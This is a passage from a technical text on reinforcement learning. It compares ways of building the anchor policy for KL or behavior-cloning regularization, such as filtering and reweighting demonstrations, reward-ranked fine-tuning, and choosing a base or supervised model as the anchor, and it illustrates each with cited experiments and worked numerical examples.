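Hu and colleagues used this filter to test how much the quality of an anchor matters. They sorted the trajectories in a dataset by return and took three subsets from the top, the middle and the bottom, each holding 5 percent of the data. They cloned a policy from each subset for 500,000 training steps. They then ran TD3+BC for a million steps with one change, which was to penalize distance from the clone's action in each situation instead of the recorded action:

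maximize, on average over situations s in the whole dataset: λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − c(s))²

Here c(s) is the clone's action. Everything else was the same as in TD3+BC. The value estimates still came from the whole dataset, so only the anchor differed between the three runs.

On all four datasets tested (medium-replay and medium-expert for Hopper and Walker2d), the policy anchored to the top clone beat the policy anchored to the bottom clone. Every trained policy also matched or beat its own anchor. Hu and colleagues plotted these results but didn't tabulate them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They also left the raw-data anchor out of this comparison, so the experiment shows that a better anchor gives a better policy, but not that a 5 percent filter beats no filter.

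The second finding has a short proof for the ideal case. Let π* be the policy that solves the KL-regularized objective with anchor π₀, and let Q be the value of each action if the anchor takes over afterwards. Then

average Q under π* ≥ average Q under π* − β · KL(π* ‖ π₀) ≥ average Q under π₀

The first step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. The second holds because π* maximizes the middle expression over a set of policies that includes the anchor, whose divergence from itself is zero. The proof assumes exact value estimates and exact optimization, which neural networks don't provide, so the claim was worth testing by experiment. The finding led Hu and colleagues to conservative policy iteration, which improves the anchor during training.

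### Reweighting whole trajectories

A fixed cutoff has to suit the share of good trajectories in the dataset. If 1 percent are good, a filter that keeps the top 10 percent passes nine weak trajectories for every good one, even if it ranks them perfectly. If half are good, the same filter discards four fifths of the good data.

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, replaced the cutoff with a smooth weight. Let Gᵢ be the return of trajectory i, rescaled so that the worst trajectory in the dataset has 0 and the best has 1. The weight is

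wᵢ = exp(Gᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(Gⱼ/α)

Training then samples each step with probability proportional to its trajectory's weight. These weights maximize the average return of the weighted data plus α times the entropy of the weights, so α plays the same role as β in the KL-regularized objective. A large α leaves the data distribution almost unchanged, while an α near zero puts nearly all the weight on the best trajectory.

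Hong and colleagues used α = 0.1 with TD3+BC, which strongly favors high-return trajectories. A trajectory with a return of 1 gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of one with a return of 0. In a dataset with 1 percent perfect and 99 percent worthless trajectories of equal length, the perfect ones would make up over 99 percent of the data the learner trains on. With α = 0.2, the value they used for CQL, the share would be 60 percent.

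Their other weighting, advantage-weighting, corrects for some trajectories starting in easier positions. It replaces Gᵢ with Gᵢ − V(sᵢ), where V(sᵢ) is the expected return from the starting state. They estimated V by linear regression on the dataset.

Hong and colleagues tested both on data from a random policy mixed with small amounts of good data, and on the standard D4RL datasets. The table gives D4RL scores for TD3+BC under each sampling method.

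| Data | Raw | Top 10% only | Return-weighted | Advantage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 5% expert, 95% random | 42 | 44 | 88 | 97 |
| Walker2d, 10% expert, 90% random | 8 | 3 | 81 | 110 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% expert, 90% random | 31 | 81 | 82 | 79 |
| Ant, 1% expert, 99% random | 25 | 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 59 | 85 | 95 | 93 |
| Walker2d, medium | 82 | 67 | 81 | 80 |
| Smallest maze | 79 | 51 | 72 | 50 |

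Reweighting helped greatly when the data was mostly bad with a little good mixed in. On ordinary datasets it made less difference on average, and it did some harm in the smallest maze. The top-10-percent filter was erratic, and with CQL as the learner it beat raw sampling on only 33 of 62 datasets, compared with 50 for each weighting.

This filter was also harsher than the one in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, because it removed the rejected trajectories from the value estimates as well as from the anchor. This may partly explain its poor results.

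A statistic that Hong and colleagues call the positive-sided variance indicates in advance whether reweighting is likely to help. It is the average, over all trajectories, of the squared amount by which a trajectory's return exceeds the dataset's mean, with trajectories below the mean counted as zero. If a share p of trajectories have return 1 and the rest 0, it equals p(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/3. Among datasets with similar average returns, the gain from reweighting grew as this variance rose. When all trajectories have similar returns, the variance is near zero and reweighting achieves little.

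The method needs complete trajectories that begin at the start of the task, because a return computed from a fragment does not reflect what happened before or after it.

### Filtering single actions

A failed trajectory can contain many good steps, and filtering by return discards them along with the bad ones. One alternative is to score each recorded action by its estimated advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the current policy would do in the same situation.

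Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Keep Doing What Worked*, built an anchor this way and called it the advantage-weighted behavior model. The weight of the step at time t, in a recorded sequence that ends at time N, is

wₜ = 1 if Rₜ − V(sₜ) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

where Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γᴺ⁻ᵗ·V(s_N) adds up the rewards that followed in the recording and the estimated value of the situation where the recording ends. The discount γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Training repeats four steps:

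1. Draw a batch of short recorded sequences and use their rewards to update the value estimate Q. The value V of a situation is the average of Q over 20 actions sampled from the current policy.
2. Compute Rₜ − V(sₜ) for every recorded step in the batch.
3. Update the anchor by cloning only the steps where this difference is zero or more.
4. Update the policy toward actions with a higher Q, subject to a limit on its average KL divergence from the anchor.

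In the last step, the developer chooses how far the policy may move from the anchor, and the algorithm finds the β that keeps it within that distance. The update still targets the same optimum, the anchor's probability times exp(Q/β).

Early in training the policy is bad, so nearly every recorded action passes the filter and the anchor covers most of the data. As the policy improves, V rises and fewer actions pass. The anchor narrows toward the best pieces of recorded behavior, but it always imitates something in the data. Siegel and colleagues also tried the smooth weight exp(Rₜ − V(sₜ)) in place of the filter and found no significant difference.

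The experiments tested the method on a simulated robot arm with seven block-handling tasks, from reaching for a block to stacking it on another and moving the hand away. The data came from an earlier learner that switched between the tasks at random, so most recordings were irrelevant or even harmful to any given task. For example, lifting a block requires a firm grip, but stacking it requires letting go. The table gives average returns, and the clone columns show how each anchor performed when it controlled the robot itself.

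| Task | No anchor | Unfiltered clone | Policy anchored to it | Filtered clone | Policy anchored to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 178.3 | 172.9 | 178.3 | 180.8 | 182.3 |
| Lift | 121.4 | 122.5 | 144.2 | 144.9 | 147.1 |
| Place precisely | 65.3 | 46.7 | 111.3 | 106.1 | 126.3 |
| Stack | 17.5 | 20.1 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 109.9 |
| Stack and move away | 0.2 | 3.5 | 53.5 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

Filtering the demonstrations made little difference on easy tasks, but on the hardest task it raised the policy's return from 53.5 to 77.9. Most of the improvement on that task came from anchoring to the unfiltered clone, which raised the return from 0.2 to 53.5 even though the clone itself scored only 3.5.

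Siegel and colleagues argue that the filter matters most when the unwanted behavior is consistent. Random mistakes average out in a clone, but the clone learns a habit or the behavior in a whole set of recordings of some other task. An anchor that systematically favors a bad response has the same fault. On four standard simulated robots, where the data came from learners practicing one task each, the filtered anchor beat the unfiltered one by smaller margins, such as 907 to 892 on a running task and 787 to 711 on a four-legged robot. On two of the four, the same learner scored higher with no anchor than with either anchor. It scored 892 on a two-legged walker, against 843 with the filtered anchor, and 599 on a one-legged hopper, against 539.

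Because the filter depends on the reward, the same recordings can produce different anchors for different goals. Siegel and colleagues computed rewards for new tasks not attempted in the data, such as bringing a block to the corner, and the method learned them from the stacking recordings. They also relearned all seven tasks on a real robot arm in under 12 hours from about two weeks of logged data. They ran only the filtered version on the real arm, so the comparison with an unfiltered anchor comes only from simulation.

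Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, dropped the separate anchor model and put the filter straight into a BC term:

loss = average over the data of −log π(a | s) · [1 if the estimated advantage of a is positive, otherwise 0]

They estimated the advantage with a learned model of the environment, which predicts the action's reward and the value of the next situation. Their method scored 194 percent on a benchmark of Atari games, against 151 percent for a leading method that plans many steps ahead. The two methods also differ in their planning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed. If no recorded action in a situation passes the filter, that situation has no anchor. A separate clone would still provide one, but only by generalizing from other situations.

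### Filtering before anchoring in language models

Language model developers can generate new demonstrations as well as filter old ones. *RAFT* (2023) introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning, in which the model writes K responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the highest-scoring one. The procedure then repeats with the improved model. One round is also called best-of-n distillation, because it trains the model to produce in one attempt a response as good as the best of several.

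The weights in this procedure depend on rank and ignore the size of the scores. If a response beats a fraction F of the model's own responses to the prompt, its weight is

w = K · F^(K−1)

With K = 8, the best response has a weight of 8 and a median one has a weight of 0.06. No response becomes more than K times as likely, however high its score. A perfect clone of the best-of-8 policy would have a KL divergence of log 8 − 7/8, about 1.2, from the original model, whatever the scale of the reward. If a program marks each answer right or wrong, the filter keeps the right ones.

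Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured how well such filtering works by itself. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter base model for mathematics, they sampled four answers per problem, trained only on the correct ones, and repeated this with the updated model. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.6 to 52.3 percent. Adding importance weights and the clipping used in PPO raised it to 56.1 percent. PPO itself reached 52.5 percent, and GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, reached 56.3 percent.

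Training on filtered self-generated answers can therefore produce a far better model than the starting one, but Xiong and colleagues used this as their complete training method and did not anchor another policy to the result. They also found that training only on correct answers quickly reduced the variety of the model's output, and that progress slowed after about 100 rounds. An anchor needs broad support, and a model that solves each problem in only one way has narrow support. It is probably better to stop after one or a few rounds and anchor to that model than to filter until accuracy stops rising.

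Filtering for correctness can also leave too many examples from easy prompts. If a model answers an easy prompt correctly 90 percent of the time and a hard one 5 percent of the time, 32 samples of each yield about 29 correct answers to the easy prompt and one or two to the hard one. Keeping them all means training mostly on what the model already knows. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that learn to judge code, reward-ranked fine-tuning scored 51.2 with every correct response and 67.2 with at most five per prompt.

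Among several filters, the one whose clone scores highest may not produce the best anchor. The experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) suggest that a high score after supervised fine-tuning can come from simpler or more uniform examples and does not reliably predict how much reinforcement learning will later improve the model. The sampling test described earlier comes closer to measuring what an anchor has to provide.

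### Lucky outcomes

Filtering demonstrations by reward can select for luck. Hong and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives 1 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5. A filter that keeps only rewards above 0.8 keeps only lucky instances of the worse action. The kept data averages 1, but a policy cloned from it averages 0.5. If the two actions are equally common in the raw data, a policy cloned from all of it averages 0.55, so filtering makes the anchor worse.

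The smooth return weights have the same problem, and at α = 0.1 they put about 96 percent of the weight on the gamble. Filtering on the advantage of the observed rewards does better. With V = 0.55, the filter keeps every instance of the safe action and the lucky half of the gambles, and the clone earns an average reward of 0.57. An accurate estimate of each action's average reward solves the problem completely, since only the safe action then has a positive advantage. But such an estimate requires data with several tries of the same action in similar situations.

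Reweighting seems to tolerate a little randomness in the actions. When Hong and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the actions in three simple control tasks with random ones, both of their weightings still beat raw sampling.

The equivalent in language models is a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options passes a filter on final answers a quarter of the time. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that filtering samples by a score for their reasoning steps as well as by their final answers gave better training results than filtering by final answers alone, whether the answer-only version drew four or eight samples per prompt.

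If two filters make unrelated mistakes, their pass rates multiply. In the worked example, a second filter as good as the first would reduce the 38 surviving answers to 19 good and 3 bad ones, or 87 percent good. If the second filter repeats the first one's mistakes, it removes nothing, and the share of good answers stays at 63 percent.

### Lost coverage and too little data

Filters that select for success remove the demonstrations in which something goes wrong. A robot's best trajectories contain few slips, so they also lack the recoveries that make a noisy expert's data useful. In a related result, Hong and colleagues found that performance rose with the average return of the training data up to a point and then began to fall, probably because the better datasets covered fewer situations and actions.

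The most general remedy is to filter only the anchor's training data and train the value estimates on the full dataset, as both Hu and colleagues and Siegel and colleagues did. The learner can still use the rejected data to find out which actions are bad, even though the anchor no longer imitates them. Filtering individual actions rather than whole attempts also helps, because it can retain a good recovery within a failed attempt.

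For language models, coverage usually refers to the range of prompts in the data. If a hard prompt has no correct response, filtering removes it entirely, and the resulting model has to generalize from its other training to handle similar prompts. A developer can sample more responses for those prompts, write demonstrations by hand, or keep the best available response even if it is imperfect.

Small filtered datasets also cause ordinary overfitting. A clone trained on 10 trajectories may copy accidental details of each. For smooth weights that sum to 1, a common measure of the remaining data is the effective number of demonstrations, 1 / Σ wᵢ². If 10 of 1,000 trajectories have a return of 1 and the rest have 0, the effective number is about 10 at α = 0.1 and about 28 at α = 0.2. Raising α or the cutoff percentage trades some quality for more data. Hu and colleagues, who trained clones on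 only 5 percent of each dataset, used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to limit overfitting.

### One flawed scorer used twice

It is convenient to filter the demonstrations with the same reward model that later supplies the reward, but doing so adds no new information. Suppose a scorer r weights the demonstrations by exp(r/α), and reinforcement learning then uses the same r with anchor strength β. The optimal policy is

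π*(y) ∝ b(y) · exp(r(y)/α) · exp(r(y)/β) = b(y) · exp(r(y) · (1/α + 1/β))

This is the policy the raw anchor would give at a smaller β. With α and β both at 0.5, the result is the same as skipping the filter and setting β to 0.25. The developer believes the anchor is constraining the policy with β at 0.5, but the protection against overoptimization is half as strong.

Filtering first also amplifies the scorer's errors. If the scorer overrates padded answers by one unit, reinforcement learning alone at β = 0.5 multiplies their odds by e², about 7. Adding the filter raises the factor to e⁴, about 55. Ranking within each prompt limits this amplification because of the cap at K, but it doesn't remove the bias.

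Random errors in the scores are less dangerous than a consistent bias, but they still do some harm. *Back to Basics* (2024) added random noise to the reward and compared reward-ranked fine-tuning with RLOO, an algorithm that learns from every sampled response instead of only the best. Under moderate and heavy noise, reward-ranked fine-tuning lost far more reward than RLOO, since noise easily changes which response ranks first. These results are evidence against the suggestion in *RAFT* that ranking would make the method robust to noisy rewards.

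The remedy is to use different scorers for the filter and the reward. The filter runs once over a fixed dataset, so its scorer can be slow and expensive, such as human judges, a program that tests the answer, or a much larger model. The reward has to score every response during training, so its scorer often has to be cheap. If only one scorer is available, the developer should treat the filter as a reduction in β and choose β accordingly. They can also check whether the filter favors a suspected habit, such as padding, by comparing the pass rates of demonstrations that have it and equally good ones that don't. If padded answers pass more often than concise ones, the filter is adding to the anchor a flaw that the reward will also favor later.

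## Choosing between the base model and the supervised model

After fine-tuning on demonstrations, filtered or not, a developer can anchor the KL term to either the SFT model or the base model it came from. Most RLHF work uses the SFT model, though the earliest of the three OpenAI papers that established the method mostly did not.

### How the supervised model became the usual anchor

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied reinforcement learning to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model. For summarization, the anchor was the pretrained model. In two other tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style. For these, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a large collection of books and used the result as the anchor. This fine-tuning taught the model what book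 text looks like, but none of the examples were chosen for their style.

They also sharpened the anchors by dividing the model's token scores by a temperature of 0.7 or 0.5 before converting them to probabilities, which shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. So an anchor can be adjusted after training.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the output varied and the reward model reliable, and in the style tasks, where people judged only style, it also helped keep the text coherent and on topic. A pretrained model is a good enough anchor for that last purpose.

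A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* fine-tuned a model on about 123,000 Reddit posts with usable summaries, started the policy from that model and penalized divergence from it. The paper kept the first two reasons for the penalty, but the third no longer applied because people now judged the whole summary.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also anchors to a supervised model, but one tuned more lightly than the SFT model it evaluates. The evaluated model went through the demonstrations 16 times. The anchor, which was also the policy's starting model, went through them twice, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in, and β was 0.02. The InstructGPT team tried one and two passes with 0, 10 and 50 percent pretraining text. Only the 10 percent mix stood out, and the final policy didn't seem sensitive to the choice.

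| Work | Anchor | Responses that people compared to train the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarization | Pretrained GPT-2 | From the pretrained model, later also from the policy in training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | GPT-2 tuned on books | Mainly from the tuned GPT-2 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Model tuned on Reddit summaries | From the supervised model, the current policy, people and simple baselines |
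| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned lightly on demonstrations | Mostly from supervised models, some from trained policies |

In each case the anchor was close to a model whose responses people had rated. The shift from base to supervised anchors followed a shift in the reward model's data, as a developer should want if the anchor is mainly meant to limit overoptimization.

More recent descriptions differ on which model is the reference. Lambert writes that it is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) allows either a frozen copy of the supervised model or the pretrained base model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) says the reference is often the "base model" before fine-tuning.

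The term "base model" has become ambiguous. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses it for the model its policy starts from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one. To compare two papers' anchors, a reader has to check what each model was trained on before reinforcement learning.

### What each model carries into training

A base model has learned to continue almost any kind of text, so it gives some probability to a wide range of styles and strategies, but most of its continuations are not answers. When the InstructGPT team asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote several more story prompts. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options, although it did answer that question about half the time. *RLSR* (2025) also reports that base models often repeat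 themselves or extend the input.

Part of this weakness comes from format. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt began with a few well-chosen examples. In principle, a developer could use such a prompted base model as the anchor, since computing the penalty requires only its log-probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the response format and narrows the range of its outputs. Two bias tests by the InstructGPT team indirectly measure this narrowing. In each, the models chose between two sentences that differed in a detail such as a pronoun. The entropy of the choice is 1 bit when a model has no preference. On one test it fell from 0.735 bits for the largest GPT-3 to 0.503 for the SFT model, and on the other from 0.410 to 0.241. The SFT model was more certain of its choices, whether or not they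 followed a stereotype.

The SFT model's scores on older benchmarks fell as well. On the SQuADv2 reading test, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 and the SFT model 57.7. On DROP, which requires reasoning over a passage, the scores were 27.5 and 15.8. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the DROP gap disappeared (35.3 and 35.9) and the SQuADv2 gap shrank to about 4 points. The SFT model still had much of the ability but no longer used it without examples.

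The SFT model also inherits its demonstrators' habits. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarization policy from pretrained GPT-2 and another from a model tuned on human-written summaries. The two runs probably had different anchors too. The table compares the two policies on Reddit posts and news articles.

| Measure | Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model | Reinforcement learning from the supervised model |
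|---|---|---|
| Preferred in head-to-head comparisons, Reddit | 80% | 20% |
| Preferred in head-to-head comparisons, news | 74% | 26% |
| Whole sentences copied from the source, Reddit | 71% | 6% |
| Whole sentences copied from the source, news | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries out of 30, Reddit | 26 | 11 |
| Accurate summaries out of 30, news | 29 | 20 |

The supervised model had learned to paraphrase but did it badly, often swapping names. Reinforcement learning reduced this fault but did not remove it. The policy that started from the pretrained model learned to copy whole sentences, which is an easy way to be accurate. People preferred its output even to the human-written summaries, though Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copying because it was quick. Starting from the supervised model therefore preserved a flaw from the demonstrations, while starting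 from the pretrained model let the policy drift toward exploiting a flaw in the reward.

### An example in which the better anchor depends on β

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for working through a hard question and checking its steps, 0.6 on average for an ordinary answer, and 0 for anything else. The base model rarely produces either of the first two responses, but its training data includes examples of people checking their work. The SFT model has learned to give ordinary answers and almost never checks its steps.

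The optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. For the SFT anchor at β = 0.5, the weights are 0.001 · e² = 0.007 for self-checking, 0.4 · e^1.2 = 1.328 for ordinary answers and 0.599 for everything else. They add up to 1.934, so the expected reward is

(0.007 · 1 + 1.328 · 0.6) / 1.934 ≈ 0.42

The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Anchor | Probability of self-checking | Probability of an ordinary answer | Expected reward at β = 0.5 | Expected reward at β = 0.2 |
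|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| SFT model, ordinary demonstrations | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| SFT model, self-checking demonstrations | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

With strong anchoring, the SFT model is the better anchor because it already does something useful, while the base-anchored policy still puts three quarters of its probability on worthless responses. With weak anchoring, the base model is better. At β = 0.2, the reward can raise the base-anchored policy's probability of self-checking from 0.02 to 0.61, for an average reward of 0.73. The SFT-anchored policy still gives ordinary answers a probability of 0.91, so its average reward is just below the 0.6 they receive. The two anchors tie at a β of about 0.26. Reaching 0.73 with the SFT anchor would require lowering β to about 0.076.

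If the reward is a learned proxy that the policy could exploit, a developer needs a strong anchor and should therefore lean toward the SFT model. The base model becomes more attractive when a program checks the answers and β can be small. The third row is better than both at either setting, which suggests that the content of the demonstrations matters more than whether the model went through supervised training.

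Anchors should be compared by the quality of the policies they produce, not by the value of the regularized objective. At β = 0.2, the objective's optimal value is 0.43 with the SFT anchor and 0.32 with the base anchor, even though the base-anchored policy earns more reward. The objective penalizes each policy for its distance from its own anchor, and the base-anchored policy has moved much further.

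### DeepSeek's case against the supervised stage

The company DeepSeek made the best-known argument for skipping supervised fine-tuning in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It argues that human-written answers are not always the best training targets because they often leave out reflection and verification. People who write up a solution usually show the steps that worked and omit the wrong turns and checks, so a model trained on their answers learns to omit them too. DeepSeek therefore trained R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model, by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

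In the example above, the argument would be that supervised fine-tuning cut the probability of self-checking from 0.02 to 0.001. R1-Zero's success shows that a strong base model already has enough reasoning ability for reinforcement learning to build on. It doesn't show how much a supervised stage would have hurt, because that would require a comparison run starting from a supervised model.

The base model's training data also matters. DeepSeek says its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't add synthetic data on purpose. A base model trained on less of this material might be much less likely to check its own work, which would weaken the argument for starting from it.

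Starting from the base model also had a drawback. R1-Zero mixed languages in its responses unless the reward discouraged it, which DeepSeek thinks may be because its pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. The main DeepSeek-R1 model did get supervised training before reinforcement learning, on "cold-start" examples that gave it a usable format.

Many developers now avoid the problem by using demonstrations written by models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys open attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Most of the supervised datasets it describes contain reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and they range from 817 examples to 1.4 million. These demonstrations include the reflection that human answers leave out, so a model trained on them is closer to the third row of the table than to the second. DeepSeek's objection therefore applies mainly to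 supervised fine-tuning on polished human answers.

### Separating the anchor from the starting point

The supervised model is usually both the anchor and the starting point, as *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) note. Most experiments therefore change both together, so their results don't show which one mattered.

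With a fixed anchor and a positive β, the optimal policy depends on the anchor, the reward and β, but not on the starting point. The starting point determines which responses the policy samples early in training, and so how quickly training can find the good ones. In the example, a policy that starts from the base model and draws 16 responses to a prompt has a 28 percent chance of producing at least one self-checking response, compared with 1.6 percent for a policy that starts from the SFT model. If training stops early, the starting point can matter more than the anchor.

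Combining the two models can also lower the reward. If the policy starts from the SFT model, which earns 0.24 in the example, and is anchored to the base model with β = 0.5, the optimal policy earns only 0.20. Training would pull the policy back toward the base model and undo part of the supervised stage, because the reward at that β is too weak to offset the penalty for the distance between the two models. A policy that starts from the SFT model needs a smaller β with a base anchor than with an SFT anchor.

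#### Different supervised starts, no anchor

Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, tested how the starting point affects the result of reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the same small experimental model on three sets of reasoning examples, each distilled from a different frontier model (Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b). They then trained the three resulting models with the same reinforcement learning recipe, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. All three finished with about the same accuracy on competition problems.

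Zheng and colleagues conclude that differences between starting models should vanish with enough training, if the training is stable. Their stability techniques are necessary for this. In their other experiments, runs without these techniques collapsed early, and someone comparing unstable runs could easily mistake an early collapse for the effect of a bad starting model.

The result covers a narrow range of starting points, since all three came from strong reasoning models and none from human demonstrations or the base model without fine-tuning. The objective also had no KL term tying the policy to an anchor, so the influence of the starting point could fade during training. A fixed anchor keeps its influence however long training runs. The finding is encouraging for a developer with mediocre demonstrations who plans to train for a long time without a KL term, but it provides little evidence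 about using the SFT model as a fixed anchor.

#### An anchor that lacks the desired behavior

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that researchers have studied how to penalize distance from the anchor but neglected which model to use as the anchor. It warns against a common shortcut, in which a developer distills a model into a smaller one and then runs RLHF on the small model, which also serves as the anchor. Distillation tends to keep frequent behaviors and drop rare ones. If the behavior people want is rare, the small model seldom samples it, and the KL term penalizes the policy for bringing it back.

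The first test used a toy problem in which the true distribution had eight clusters of points. A broad model covered six of them, and a distilled model covered three or four. The reward favored points near one chosen cluster. The broad model started with more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the distilled model that covered three clusters. Over 20 random seeds, aligning the broad model and then distilling it gave higher rewards and more consistent results than distilling first, even when the distilled model was trained for longer.

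The comparison was repeated with small language models from the SmolLM2 family. One pipeline aligned a 360-million-parameter model and then distilled it to 135 million parameters. The other distilled first and then aligned the 135-million-parameter model. With PPO, aligning first gave better reward and coverage, averaged over three seeds.

The language model test is weaker evidence than the toy problem. The two pipelines differed in anchor, starting point and model size, so any of the three could explain the gap. The reward also favored text to which another small model assigned high probability, and that model had been trained to concentrate on common text. The test therefore doesn't check whether the anchor blocks a rare and valuable strategy.

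Part of the theoretical argument also depends on where the policy starts. Cha and Cho point out that the KL penalty on a response grows without limit as the anchor's probability for it approaches zero. But if the policy starts from the anchor, both give the response the same probability, so the penalty starts at zero and grows only as the policy moves away. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two adds a penalty of 13.1 times β, which is 6.6 units of reward at β = 0.5 and 0.26 at β = 0.02. Early in training, the larger obstacle is that the policy almost never samples the response.

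The same applies to their analysis of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They warn that learning stalls when the anchor ranks a pair the wrong way. The DPO gradient shrinks as the policy's log-odds for the preferred response rise above the anchor's, but the two are equal at the start of a normal run, so the gradient starts at half its maximum however badly the anchor ranks the pair. Learning would stall from the beginning only if the policy started from a different model that ranked the pair much better than the anchor did.

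#### Changing only the anchor

Few experiments keep the starting model fixed and change only the anchor. The clearest is a small one in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Reinforcement learning had lowered the models' scores on public benchmarks, and the InstructGPT team tested whether a stronger KL term would prevent this. They tried a range of β values on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the usual anchor, and again with the original GPT-3 as the anchor. The policy started from the same supervised model in both cases.

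Anchoring to the base model and anchoring to the supervised model gave similar results. Even a β of 2, which is 100 times the default, did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and a large β sharply reduced the reward. Adding a loss on pretraining text restored the scores and reduced the reward only slightly.

A likely reason is that a KL term compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts. Those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and few resembled a reading test, so anchoring to the base model couldn't protect its skills on reading tests. A developer who wants to keep a base model's abilities should add prompts that use those abilities to the training mix, or add a loss on pretraining text as the InstructGPT team did.

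This is one experiment on one small model, with an anchor that differed only slightly from GPT-3. It measured benchmark scores and reward, but not human preferences between the two policies. It also didn't involve long reasoning, where base and supervised models probably differ more. A proper test would start from both the base and SFT models, train each with both anchors, and repeat all four combinations at several values of β, since the example above shows that the ranking can reverse.

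### Whether to drop the KL term

Removing the KL term avoids the choice of anchor. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* cites four works from 2025 that got better results without the term. *Scaling Up RL* cites four projects that argue for removing it, including DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system for language models. These projects argue that a model's output naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to reason at length.

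Longer responses make the problem worse in some algorithms. DeepSeek explains that PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so the total grows with response length and can discourage long reasoning. Suppose the policy diverges from the anchor by 0.01 per token on average and β is 0.02. A response of 100 tokens loses 0.02 in reward, and one of 10,000 tokens loses 2, which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. GRPO instead adds the penalty directly to the training loss.

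NVIDIA's researchers accept that dropping the KL term often suits base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Such a model has to change a great deal before it reasons well, and the term penalizes change. Their own starting model already wrote coherent reasoning, and they argue that a small KL term helps in that case by keeping the policy's output varied, stabilizing training and limiting overfitting to flaws in the reward.

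The researchers set β to 0.0001. By the log-odds rule, with rewards between 0 and 1, a reward difference of 1 would offset anchor odds of e^10,000 to 1. GRPO rescales the rewards, so this figure is only rough, but an anchor this weak hardly affects the final optimum. Any benefit probably comes from slowing the policy's movement toward that optimum. Over a long run, the penalty still grew until it began to hold back learning, so they periodically replaced the anchor.

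The evidence is a comparison of training runs from the same starting model. Without a KL term or any other countermeasure, the variety of the output fell sharply early in training and stayed low. A KL term with β = 0.0001 kept the output more varied, but so did two methods that use no anchor, including DAPO's looser clipping of upward changes in probability. The comparison supports a small KL term as one of several ways to keep output varied. It doesn't test the claim about base models, because none of the runs started from one.

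The anchor may have little effect on accuracy when a program checks the answers. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Training without the KL term raised the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.5 to 54.0 percent. Training with the term gave slightly lower accuracy and more concise answers.

Removing the anchor doesn't make a policy explore new strategies. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the KL term confines models to reasoning the reference model already produces, but a policy tends to stay near its starting model even without the term. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove the term, reverse its direction, replace it with another divergence or weaken it over time. It concludes that relaxing the anchor is not a principled solution, since reinforcement learning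 with checkable rewards mostly sharpens reasoning the model already had.

With a learned reward model, dropping the KL term can make the policy worse. The InstructGPT team had people rate outputs from policies trained with different values of β, the coefficient on that term. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

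## Using another model, or several, as the anchor

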